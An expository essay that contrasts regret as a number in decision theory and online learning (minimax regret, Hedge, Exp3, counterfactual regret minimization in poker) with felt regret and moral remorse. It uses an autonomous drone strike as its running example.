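# Regret in decision theory and reinforcement learning versus moral remorse

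## Regret as a number and remorse as a moral response

In decision theory and machine learning, regret is a number that measures how much worse a choice, or a long run of choices, did than some alternative. In everyday English, regret is a feeling, and remorse is the narrower response of a person who recognises that they have wronged somebody. Statisticians took up the numerical sense in the 1950s, economists built a theory around the feeling in the 1980s, and designers of learning software now use the number as a standard measure of performance. The shared word matters a good deal for machines that can kill. If a weapon scores its past strikes and adjusts its later ones, an engineer can correctly describe it as "reducing regret", and a reader can easily mistake that for a claim that the machine has a conscience.

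### One strike and what people may regret about it

Suppose an armed drone fires on a truck its operators have been hunting. The missile destroys the truck and kills two passersby. A week later, an analyst uses the footage and a scoring sheet to calculate how much better waiting would have scored. A planner notes that the strike went far worse than forecast. A ministry spokesman regrets the loss of life, which commits him to very little. The officer who approved the strike lies awake going over the two minutes in which she could have held off. She may also come to think that she wronged those two people and owes something to their families, which goes well beyond wishing the day had turned out differently.

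The analyst and the planner are both doing arithmetic with precisely defined terms. A loss is a number measuring how bad an outcome is, set by whoever designs or evaluates the system. A comparator is the alternative used to judge a choice, such as another action or the best fixed rule in hindsight. Mathematical regret is the loss from the choice minus the loss from the comparator. Disappointment is the gap between an action's actual outcome and its expected outcome, so it doesn't involve an alternative action.

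Here are some invented losses for the strike. The expected loss in the last column is the average of the losses under the two outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

| Action | Two bystanders near the truck (chance 0.1) | Nobody near (chance 0.9) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Waiting has a loss of 6 in either case because the truck gets away. A reader may find it obscene that a truck's escape counts more than half as much as two deaths. The ethical judgments in such a table are in its entries, which somebody chose before anyone computed a regret.

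Regret is the difference between the actual loss and the lowest loss in the same column. The drone fired when bystanders were present, for a loss of 10, and waiting would have led to a loss of 6, so the regret is 10 − 6 = 4. Disappointment is the difference between the actual loss and the expected loss for the same row. Firing had an expected loss of 1, so the disappointment is 10 − 1 = 9. If the officer had waited and the street had been empty, her regret would have been 6 − 0 = 6, the largest in the table, even though nobody died. Her disappointment would have been zero because the loss from waiting was exactly what she expected.

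The size of a regret also depends on which alternatives the analyst lists. If the drone could also use a smaller warhead, with a loss of 2 when bystanders are near, the regret of the same strike would rise from 4 to 8, while the disappointment would stay at 9. Machine learning mostly uses a long-run version called external regret, which compares performance over many rounds with that of the best single fixed rule.

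Psychologists make a related distinction between regret and disappointment. Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, defines regret as the emotion people feel when they realise or imagine that they would be better off had they acted differently. It comes with a sinking feeling, an urge to kick oneself and a wish to undo the event. Disappointment follows an outcome that falls short of expectation, and disappointed people typically do not feel responsible for it. In a study of dissatisfied customers that he ran with Rik Pieters, the regretful ones tended to switch to another provider and keep quiet about it, while the disappointed ones complained more to other people. The human distinction therefore depends on responsibility, which the table does not record, as well as on what the outcome is compared with.

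### Choosing so as to limit the worst regret

The expected losses above depend on the probability that bystanders are near, which is often unknown. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. In the table, the worst loss is 10 for firing and 6 for waiting, so a commander who follows Wald's rule waits.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) applies the same rule to regrets. (His term for regret is "loss", and his term for loss is "negative income".) The commander finds the lowest loss in each column, which is 6 with bystanders and 0 without, and subtracts it from every entry in that column. Firing then has regrets of 4 and 0, and waiting has regrets of 0 and 6. The worst regret is 4 for firing and 6 for waiting, so a commander who wants to minimize his greatest possible regret fires,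 and if the bystanders are there, they die. He would wait only if their deaths were counted as a loss of more than 12.

That result shows that a "regret-minimising" choice need not be a careful one. The full rule is stranger, because Savage followed Wald in allowing the decision-maker to randomise. If the commander fires with probability *p*, his expected regret is 4*p* when bystanders are near and 6(1 − *p*) when they are not. The larger of these is smallest at *p* = 0.6, where both equal 2.4. Under a strict application of the minimax regret rule, he would therefore choose at random, with a 60% chance of firing.

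Wald's rule of minimising the worst loss kept the drone from firing, but it can make evidence worthless, which is a reason to measure regret instead. Savage gives the example of a man whose ladder may be defective. Replacing it loses him 1 unit whatever its condition, a fall loses him 10, and using a sound ladder gains him 1. If he follows Wald's rule, he throws the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound.

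The strike has the same structure. Suppose the drone carries a second sensor that is wrong about bystanders one time in ten. If the commander fires only when the sensor reads clear, his expected loss with bystanders present is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. This is more than the 6 he can guarantee by always waiting, so under Wald's rule he ignores the sensor, as he would any imperfect sensor. Under the regret rule he uses it, because trusting the sensor has a worst-case expected regret of 0.6, which comes from the chance that the truck escapes down an empty street, compared with 2.4 for the wheel.

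The two rules give the same result whenever every column has an action with zero loss, because then there is nothing to subtract. Wald considered such problems typical, so Savage disclaimed most of the credit for the regret version.

He did not think the rule was a good general guide, either. As a counterexample, he gave an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under the rule, a person would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone in 1954 would have thought it sound to bet against obsolescence. He found the rule tolerable when the worst regret was small, and cheap observations can often make it small. In the 1971 preface to the second edition, he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistical schools that treat probability as long-run frequency.

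He also rejected the word "regret", which some colleagues had proposed for his quantity, because it seemed to him "charged with emotion" and liable to mislead. He thought people would suppose that the decision-maker necessarily finds out how much better he could have done, when usually he does not. If no camera ever films the street again, the regret of the strike is still 4, whether or not anyone feels anything about it.

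### When people choose in order to avoid the feeling

In 1982, economists took up the feeling of regret, which Savage had wanted to keep out. People do not always choose among gambles as if they were maximising the expected utility of their final wealth (utility being a number for how much they value an outcome). One common explanation was that consistency demands too much calculation. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bell, 1982) explored another explanation, that money alone does not fully describe an outcome for the person who experiences it. Somebody who learns that another option would have paid better may feel a sense of loss, and may give up some money in advance to avoid that feeling. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year, in which people also feel the opposite emotion, rejoicing, when the option they rejected turns out worse.

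A person receives *x* and learns that the rejected option would have brought *y*. If we ignore rejoicing, the person values the result at *x* − *R*(*y* − *x*), where *R* is the pain of missing out. *R* grows with the gap and is zero if the rejected option would have been no better.

A small example shows how the regret term can change a choice. A coin lies under a cup. You can take 40 dollars, or you can bet on the coin and get 100 dollars if it lies heads up and nothing if it lies tails up. The bet is worth 50 dollars on average. Suppose that each dollar of regret feels as bad as losing 80 cents. If you bet and see tails, you have missed 40 dollars, which feels as bad as losing 32. That happens half the time, so the bet is worth 50 − 16 = 34 dollars. If the coin stays hidden when you don't bet, you should take the 40 dollars. If it will be revealed either way, taking the 40 dollars can also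 cause regret. Half the time you will see heads and know that you missed 60 dollars, which feels as bad as losing 48, so the safe choice is worth only 40 − 24 = 16 dollars and you should bet.

The mathematical regret of taking the 40 dollars when the coin lies heads up is 60 dollars whether or not a cup covers the coin, but the felt regret depends on somebody lifting the cup.

People's choices seem to depend partly on what they expect to learn afterward. Zeelenberg describes three experiments that he and his colleagues published in 1996, in which participants chose between two gambles of roughly equal appeal, one riskier than the other. Participants always learned the result of the gamble they chose. Some knew they would also learn the safer gamble's result either way, and most of them chose the safer gamble, which meant they would not find out what the riskier one would have paid. Those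 who knew they would learn the riskier gamble's result either way chose the riskier one more often. In one of the experiments, participants also gave reasons for their choices, and those expecting this additional feedback mentioned regret more often than a control group did.

Felt regret also changes later behaviour. In another experiment, Zeelenberg and Jane Beattie had participants offer a stranger a share of a sum of money. If the stranger refused, both would get nothing. The "stranger" was a preset computer program, which accepted the offer. The experimenters then told some participants that they could have offered 2 guilders less and still had a deal, and others that they could have offered 10 less. The second group felt more regret, and they offered less in a new round with another responder. Based on a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed the difference to the regret itself.

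A few lines of code could produce the same pattern by storing the number 10 and lowering the next offer. We couldn't tell the person from the program by their offers alone, which is why it is hard to infer a conscience from improved behaviour. Zeelenberg thinks it is not strictly rational to let past regret influence a decision, because decisions should depend on future outcomes. He still calls it functional because it may help people learn from their mistakes, and this function is the easiest part of regret to build into a machine.

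Regret theory leaves out self-blame, which bears directly on the officer's case. Sugden acknowledged in 1985 that how strongly people regret a decision may depend on how much they blame themselves for it, as well as on what they missed. Vravosinos uses the passage as an epigraph in *Regret blame and division of responsibility in games*. Sugden thought the omission was a useful simplification for many problems but a serious obstacle to extending the theory. The 1982 theory assigns the same regret to two officers who face the same table, fire, and kill the same two people, even if one checked every feed and the other checked none.

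### Remorse, guilt and self-review

Remorse requires more than self-blame, which a gambler can feel over a bet that hurt nobody else. It is the response of someone who recognises that they have wronged another. Guilt can mean the fact of having done wrong, which is the sense used in court, or the painful feeling of believing that one has done wrong, and either can occur without the other. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term agent-regret for what people feel about harm they caused, even without fault.

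Changing what one entry in the table stands for shows how different the number is from all of these. If the entry of 10 stood for a wrecked drone instead of two dead people, every regret and disappointment would stay the same, and so would every recommendation that follows from them, but the officer would have nothing left to feel remorse about.

Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards or losses for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored better. An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision once a person has activated it. Self-review is any process by which a system assesses its past action and changes its later behaviour as a result. This definition is deliberately broad enough to cover a gun that corrects its aim after a miss, and it leaves open whether the system is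 doing anything more than correcting itself.

In a version of the story without the officer, the drone chooses the target, fires, scores the strike and raises the threshold for its next shot. One question is whether the regret this machine implements would be a comparison with another action, a check against its own forecast, or a response to the two people it killed. Another is what its makers, or the army that uses it, may then claim about its conscience.

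## A learning algorithm that chooses among firing rules

Suppose the drone's software has four engagement rules and must follow one of them in each of 10,000 decisions. Under rule A, the drone must watch a target for twenty minutes before it may fire, under rule B for ten, and under rule C for two. Rule D lets it fire at once. After each decision, a scorer records a loss of 1 if the drone killed a bystander or lost the target, and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows in advance which rule will do best, and the enemy may change its habits halfway through.

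If the learner makes *L* errors and the best single rule would have made *B*, its external regret is *L* − *B*. If rule A would have made 200 errors and every other rule more, a learner that made 260 has a regret of 60. A learner that followed rule A throughout has a regret of zero, even though some of its 200 errors resulted in deaths. One that switched rules at the right moments might make only 190 errors, for a regret of −10. External regret measures how well the learner chose from the rules on its list, so a learner can have zero regret and still make many errors if all those rules are bad.

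In 1957, the statistician James Hannan showed that a player in a repeated game can bring this regret, averaged over the rounds, towards zero whatever the opponent does. Researchers now call algorithms with this property "Hannan consistent". The survey *Online Learning* (2018) applies the term to Hedge, which it credits to a 1997 paper by Freund and Schapire and describes as perhaps the best-known method for problems of this type.

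### How Hedge picks a rule

Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the algorithm in a few lines. For the drone, they come to this:

1. Before the first decision, give every rule a weight of 1.
2. Pick a rule at random, with a chance equal to its share of the total weight, and follow it.
3. Find the loss of every rule in that decision, including the three that the drone did not follow.
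4. Multiply each rule's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that rule's loss, and go back to step 2.

The number η (eta) sets how sharply the learner reacts to an error. With *N* rules and *T* decisions, a good choice is η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which is 0.033 here. A rule that errs loses about 3.3% of its weight, and a rule that does not err keeps all of it. If each rule errs at a steady rate, the chances of following them develop like this:

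| Rule | Errors per 100 decisions | Chance of following it after 100 decisions | Chance after 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33% | 71% |
| B | 5 | 30% | 26% |
| C | 12 | 24% | 2.5% |
| D | 30 | 13% | under 0.01% |

After 100 decisions, rule D has made 30 errors, and the drone still has a 13% chance of following it next time. A larger η would lower that chance faster, but it would also penalize a good rule too heavily for a run of bad luck.

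The guarantee depends on the random draw. If an opponent could predict which rule the drone would follow, he could make only that rule fail each time, and the drone would err 10,000 times. Those errors would be divided among the four rules, so the best rule would have erred at most 2,500 times, and the regret would be at least 7,500.

With the draw, the expected regret is at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2), or about 83 errors. The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which starts at *N*. The sum can never fall below the weight of the best rule, and that weight ends at e^(−η*B*), because the best rule errs *B* times. The sum also shrinks whenever the learner is likely to err. If the rules that err in some round hold a share *q* of the total weight, then *q* is the learner's chance of erring too, and the sum shrinks by the factor 1 − *q*(1 − e^(−η)). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that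 this factor is at most e^(−η*q* + η²/8). After *T* rounds, the sum is therefore no more than *N* × e^(−η*L* + η²*T*/8), where *L* is now the learner's expected number of errors. Since the sum is at least e^(−η*B*), taking logarithms gives

*L* − *B* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The term (ln *N*)/η is the part of the bound that comes from starting without knowing which rule is best, and η*T*/8 is the part that comes from overreacting to single errors. The value of η above makes them equal, at about 41.6 each, which add up to the 83. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the same η and the same bound. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use a cruder estimate, with η*T*/2 instead of η*T*/8, which doubles the bound to 167, and leave the sharper version as an exercise.

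The bound of 83 errors covers the worst possible sequence of losses between 0 and 1. With the steady error rates in the table, the expected regret would be about 42. Even 83 errors are only 0.8% of the decisions, but regret counts only *additional* errors. If rule A errs 200 times, the guarantee allows the drone an expected 283 errors, 200 of which don't count as regret.

### When nobody sees what the other rules would have done

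Hedge needs each rule's loss after every decision. When the drone trains on archived footage, a scorer can supply these losses because the footage shows what happened in the street two, ten and twenty minutes later. After a real strike, no footage shows what would have happened without it. If the drone followed rule D and fired at once, the scorer can't see the twenty minutes that rule A would have faced, when the truck might have driven off or the passersby might have moved on.

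Researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine he played. The standard algorithm for it is Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". It keeps Hedge's weights but has to estimate the losses. It divides the loss of the rule the drone followed by the probability of following that rule, and enters zero for all the others. If rule D had a 5% chance of being followed and led to an error, its estimated loss is 1/0.05 = 20. In the other 95% of cases, its estimated loss is zero whatever the rule would have done, so the estimate averaged over the learner's random draws equals the true loss.

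The estimates are right on average but very noisy, so learning takes longer. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the bound √(2*TN* ln *N*), which is about 333 errors for the drone, or 3.3% of its decisions. That is four times the bound for Hedge. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of rules, so with 100 rules it would be twenty.

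This bound applies to pseudo-regret, a somewhat weaker measure that compares the learner with the rule that has the lowest expected loss, rather than the rule that turned out best. According to *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016), such a bound carries over to the expected regret if the losses do not depend on the learner's earlier choices. That condition fails in a war if the enemy watches the drone and responds by parking beside schools, because the losses then depend on what the learner did before.

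The drone can learn how well rule D works only by following it, which means firing at once at a number of targets. People don't usually mind this sort of exploration when an algorithm is choosing between two web advertisements.

### Comparing the learner with something better than one fixed rule

External regret can be low even when the learner does poorly, because it compares the learner only with the best single rule, which may itself perform poorly. Suppose that, in another run, the learner followed rule A by day and rule B by night, and made 100 errors with each. Rule C would have made 160 errors by day and 40 by night, when targets seldom stay put for ten minutes. If no single rule would have made fewer than 200 errors overall, the external regret is zero. Yet the learner could have avoided 60 errors by replacing rule B with rule C every time.

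Swap regret detects this. For each rule, the analyst takes all the decisions in which the learner followed it and calculates the most errors the learner could have avoided by using one other rule in all of them. Swap regret is the sum of these numbers. In this example, it is 60 if no rule made fewer errors than A by day. It can never be lower than the external regret, because the analyst also considers replacing every rule with the same one.

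Both measures take the situations as given, including those the learner caused. A bad strike may turn a village against the army, so that every rule does worse there for a year, but neither kind of regret counts those worse results against the learner. In reinforcement learning, where actions affect what happens next, the usual comparator is the optimal policy. (A policy specifies an action for every situation.) Regret is the reward this policy would collect from the same starting point, in the situations its own actions lead to, minus the reward the learner collected.

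*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows how much this choice can affect regret, using a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell them apart. Once the learner is in Hell, every action earns the same low reward, so its regret there is zero if we compare its actions only with the others available. But if we compare it with a policy that went to Heaven, its regret over *T* steps is *T* − 1, almost the maximum possible.

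They then split regret into two parts, one from being in worse situations than the comparator and one from choosing worse actions in the situations one is in. An army that asks only whether each strike was reasonable at the time is measuring the second part, so it could score well throughout a campaign that had gone wrong in the first week.

### Who calculates the regret

None of these learners needs to calculate its regret. Hedge stores four weights, and its update does not use the best rule in hindsight, which nobody can identify until the 10,000 decisions are over. Exp3 could not calculate its regret even then, because it never receives the losses of the rules it did not choose. Regret is a tool for the analyst, who proves a theorem about it or calculates it afterwards from fuller records. The 2016 bandit paper describes it as "a measure for the cost of not knowing the best arm", where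 an arm is one of the slot machines.

An analyst can calculate the regret of anything that makes choices, including a coin, or a drone that has followed rule D from the start and never learned. Researchers have calculated it for language models from a log of their choices. Some programs store regrets and act on them, as poker programs do with a quantity called counterfactual regret, but they are a special case. A manufacturer's claim that a weapon "minimises regret" may be true because of a proof about the software, even if the software stores no regrets.

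### Deaths that the average absorbs

Researchers call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per decision goes to zero as the number of decisions grows. The name is unfortunate for an algorithm whose errors might kill people, because its total regret can still grow. For Hedge, the bound on average regret falls from 0.83% over 10,000 decisions to 0.083% over a million, while the bound on total regret rises from 83 additional errors to about 833. If one in ten of those errors killed somebody, the guarantee would allow 8 deaths over 10,000 decisions and 83 over a million.

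Each death adds a fixed amount to the total in this calculation, and the learner can lower the average by making more decisions. That makes sense for money, because an investor who loses a dollar on Monday can win it back on Tuesday and be as well off as before. But if the drone kills a man on Monday, avoiding further killings does not return him to his family or make up for what it did to him.

The mathematics has a version of this problem too, because the bounds assume that no single loss is larger than 1. If a single loss can be as large as 500, the bound of 83 becomes 41,600, and if losses have no limit, there is no bound. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes in some form that mistakes are recoverable. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the learner can get from any situation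 to any other, or that somebody periodically resets it to the start. Both assumptions can hold in a simulator. Algorithms that rely on them essentially try everything to see what works, and the researchers object: "We do not want autonomous weapons or surgical robots to try all possible behaviors."

### Learning without the fatal mistake

In their alternative, the payoff in each round is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The payoffs are multiplied instead of added, which gives the chance of getting through all the rounds. Keeping that chance high is much more demanding than achieving a good average, because even a risk of one in 10,000 per decision leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 decisions.

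The learner may ask a mentor, such as a human operator, what to do. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus its own. This total regret, not just the average per round, must go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The share of rounds in which the learner needs the mentor should also keep shrinking.

In general, this is impossible. To prove it, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections and choose the safe action in each one independently, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. A learner that asks too rarely never gets an answer for most of the sections and has to guess in them. Each wrong guess carries little risk, but the learner makes so many that catastrophe becomes nearly certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it every time.

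They get a positive result by restricting how complicated the mentor's policy can be and by assuming that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Their algorithm runs a version of Hedge over the candidate policies. Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking ensures that the mistakes happen in familiar situations, where they are unlikely to be fatal.

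This learner never observes its payoffs, because in life we see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It therefore can't calculate its regret in any round, but the theorem still guarantees that its total regret goes to zero. Regret is measured against the mentor, so if the operator approves strikes that kill bystanders, a learner that copies him perfectly has no regret. The three researchers recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that without one, it may be better to avoid the application.

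The 2025 paper extends the result to learners that must also earn a high reward, in an environment with no resets and with steps that cannot be undone. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first guarantee of this kind that allows for infinitely many situations. They acknowledge that the algorithm is far from practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and nobody has one. The share of decisions on which it must ask the mentor also falls very slowly. If ten numbers describe a situation, the number of questions over *T* decisions grows roughly as *T*^(21/22). For 10,000 decisions that is about 6,600 questions, ignoring constants that could make the number larger or smaller, and answering that many would save a drone operator little work.

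In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that has no mentor but can abstain instead of acting. Abstaining always brings a reward of zero. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, although similar situations bring similar rewards. They show that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret from that one action. They also show that if every situation is far from anything familiar, the learner cannot explore safely, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero.

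Their own algorithm acts only in familiar situations. It divides these into cells and acts in each one until the results show with high confidence that acting there does harm, after which it always abstains in that cell. This seems sensible for a delivery robot. For a weapon, those results would be wrongful strikes, and the algorithm would have to carry out enough of them to be confident before it abstained. The assumption that abstaining is safe would also fail for any weapon that protects people, since holding fire against an incoming missile can kill them.

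Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed number of rounds. A loss of a million is ruinous over 10,000 decisions, where it averages 100 per decision, but over a trillion decisions it averages only a millionth. However large the loss from a death, it becomes negligible over a long enough run. They suggest modelling catastrophes as traps that the learner can never leave.

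*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes a filter for such traps, the "Reversibility Shield", designed for systems that learn without anyone resetting them. The filter estimates the chance that the system could return to its starting conditions after a proposed action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the filter substitutes the action with the best chance of return. This would stop a robot from driving into a ditch, but it might not stop a drone from killing somebody. A drone that fires on the truck, kills the two passersby and lands safely at its base has returned to its starting conditions, unless the designers included the people in the street in their description of those conditions.

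### A loss that counts moral harm

One could object that these regrets seem amoral only because the loss functions are crude, and that if the loss measured moral harm, with each death at its full weight, the regret would be moral regret.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) develops a theory of this kind. It assumes a correct measure of welfare, which adds up how well everyone affected is doing and how well they get along, now and in the future. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power would find the actions with the highest total. Real agents have to simplify, by lumping people together or by not looking far ahead. "Moral regret" is the welfare the ideal agent would achieve minus the welfare the real agent achieves. One strategy represents moral progress over another if it has lower expected regret with the same computing budget and mix of situations.

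The worked example is about content moderation. Two extremists influence two moderates through a fifth user, the connector, and a moderator must decide whom to sanction. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly. A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector along with the extremists, because that cuts off their influence. A planner that looks ten steps ahead accounts for the resentment that would spread from the connector to everybody else, and sanctions only the extremists. The long-run welfare scores are −0.955 for the two-step planner and −0.634 for the ten-step planner, so the two-step planner has a moral regret of about 0.32.

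If an army had a sound measure of moral harm and had to choose between two targeting systems, it should take the one with lower regret by that measure. The people those systems could harm have far more reason to care about this than about whether the system feels anything.

But this regret measures the planner's performance, much as excess mortality measures a hospital's. A good hospital tries hard to reduce its excess mortality, but the figure doesn't measure a surgeon's grief. The short-sighted planner has no access to its regret figure of 0.32, which Kanwal and colleagues obtained by simulating 2,000 steps. A planner that could run the same simulation would have left the connector alone. Moral progress, as they define it, can also happen when an engineer replaces one program with a better one. Expected regret then falls even if no human or machine looks back on the old decisions and feels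 bad about them.

A stronger form of the objection puts the moral loss inside the learner, so that it changes its behaviour because people came to harm. The drone with four rules is already a simple case, although an escaped truck lowers a rule's weight exactly as much as a death does. A better designer would set the loss for the death at 1,000 and scale the other losses to match. The drone would then move away from rule D much faster, but it would still store only the four weights, with no record of who had died.

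*Bounded Morality* does not claim that an agent feels, or ought to feel, the regret it describes. It takes the welfare measure as given, argues for no particular values, and warns against reducing moral competence to a single score.

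## Poker programs that store their regrets

The algorithm behind the best-known poker programs keeps a running total of regret for each action at each decision point and uses those totals to choose its next actions. The drone that runs Hedge, by contrast, stores four weights but no regret totals. An engineer who says that such a poker program acts on its regrets is correctly describing what is in its memory.

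### Regret matching

These programs use a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell proposed in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) and called "regret-matching". A player works out how much more each other action would have earned, then chooses at random among those that would have earned more, with probabilities proportional to the difference.

Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain the rule with rock-paper-scissors, played for a dollar a round. They count gains instead of losses, so a regret is the alternative's gain minus the chosen action's gain, which gives the same number. Suppose you show rock, your opponent shows paper, and you lose a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so your regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. You divide each regret by their sum to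 get your next mix, playing paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

The table continues the game. The first two rounds come from Neller and Lanctot's example, and the third is an addition. Each cell lists the numbers for rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Round | You show | Opponent shows | New regrets | Running totals | Next mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
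| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Rock | −1, 0, −2 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

You win the third round, so the two moves you didn't play get negative regrets. These cancel the totals for rock and scissors, so you are certain to play paper next. An opponent who has kept the same totals will now play scissors. Neller and Lanctot warn that such an opponent can exploit each bias before your regret totals correct it.

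Hart and Mas-Colell discuss this version of the rule at the end of their paper. They prove that average external regret goes to zero in the long run whatever the opponent does, a property Hannan discovered in 1957. Their main rule uses a finer comparison. If you last showed rock, you work out how much better you would have done by showing paper every time you had shown rock, and then do the same for scissors. This requires six running totals instead of three. When all players follow the main rule, their joint record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which is a pattern that a referee could produce by privately advising each player what to do, with no player able to gain by ignoring the advice.

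### Counterfactual regret in a three-card game

In a hand of poker, each player makes a sequence of choices without seeing the other's cards. In principle, a program could treat every complete plan for the game as one action and apply regret matching to the plans, but there are far too many plans. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) showed how to apply regret matching separately at each decision point. The method is called counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR.

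Neller and Lanctot teach CFR with Kuhn poker, which is played with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put a dollar in the pot and take a card. The first player may bet another dollar or check. If he bets, the second player can call by adding a dollar, or fold and lose the dollar she put in. If he checks, she may bet, and he then has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

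Suppose that the second player holds the queen and the first player has bet. He may have the jack or the king. She can't tell these situations apart, so they make up a single decision point (an "information set" in game theory), and she must use the same mix of actions in both. Before any training, all totals are zero and both players choose evenly between their actions. The first update for her queen works like this:

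1. Find the reach probabilities. She holds the queen and he holds the jack in one deal out of six, and he bets half the time, so that situation has a probability of 1/12. The situation in which he holds the king also has a probability of 1/12.
2. Find the value of each action, weighted by these probabilities. Folding loses a dollar in both situations, which gives −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. Calling wins two dollars against the jack and loses two against the king, which gives 0.
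3. Subtract the value of her current mix. She calls half the time, so the mix is worth −1/12. Her regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding.
4. Add the regrets to the running totals and apply regret matching. Only calling has a positive total, so in the next round she will call whenever she holds the queen.

The first player's totals change too. With the jack, betting did better than checking in the first round because his opponent folded half the time, so in the second round he bets every jack. But she now calls with every queen and king, so each of these bets loses two dollars. In the third round he bets the jack three times in eight, although nobody programmed him to bluff.

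A reach probability includes the deal and the other player's choices but leaves out the player's own earlier choices. The regret is "counterfactual" because it is calculated as if she had tried to reach this decision point. If her own choices counted, a player who stopped entering some position would also stop correcting her play there.

### Why the average strategy approaches equilibrium

The mixes fluctuate from round to round, so CFR returns their average. At each decision point, it weights a round's mix by the probability that the player's own choices in that round would lead there. If a round's strategy almost never reaches a decision point, its mix there has little effect on the average.

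A player's overall regret is her external regret per round, measured against the best complete strategy in hindsight. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that it is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at her decision points, so a program can reduce it by working on each decision point separately. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

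Low regret leads to good play in two-player zero-sum games, where each player wins what the other loses. Suppose the first player has won *v* dollars per round on average, and neither player has an average regret above ε. Then no fixed strategy would have won him more than *v* + ε per round against the second player's past play, or against her average strategy, which gives the same result. Likewise, no fixed strategy of hers would have held him below *v* − ε against his average strategy. If both now play their average strategies, he wins between *v* − ε and *v* + ε per round on average, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. As ε goes to zero, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the first player bluffs with the jack at most a third of the time, and the second calls with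 the queen exactly a third of the time.

This argument does not extend to three or more players. Two opponents may have changed their play together during training, and their separate averages do not preserve that connection. A strategy that did well against their actual play can then do badly against their averages.

### From limit poker to Libratus and Pluribus

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The game has nearly 10^18 states. They grouped similar hands to shrink the game to about 1.65 trillion states and 57 million decision points. The program then played two billion rounds against itself, which took less than 14 days on four processors.

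The researchers measured the resulting strategy by how much a perfect opponent could win from it within the smaller game. Such an opponent could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who always folds. After a tenth of the rounds, the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, and a perfect opponent could already win less than 13 thousandths. The general bound gives no useful guarantee here, because it allows an average regret more than a thousand times the whole range of payoffs. The researchers also derived a tighter bound for poker. An opponent in the full game might still exploit differences between hands that the program had grouped together.

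A later version, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after each round and gives later rounds more weight in the average. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), researchers used it in 2015 to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, the first time anyone had done this for a game of its kind that people play competitively.

No-limit hold'em is harder because players can choose how much to bet. In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of the two-player version against four leading professionals over 20 days. It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Its average win of about $14.70 a hand, with a "big blind" (the larger of the two forced opening bets) of $100, was far too large to put down to luck.

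Libratus calculated a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game in advance. During a hand, it solved a more detailed version of the part of the game it had reached. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains that Libratus did not solve this part in isolation, because a strategy that looks good on its own can fit badly with the rest of the plan.

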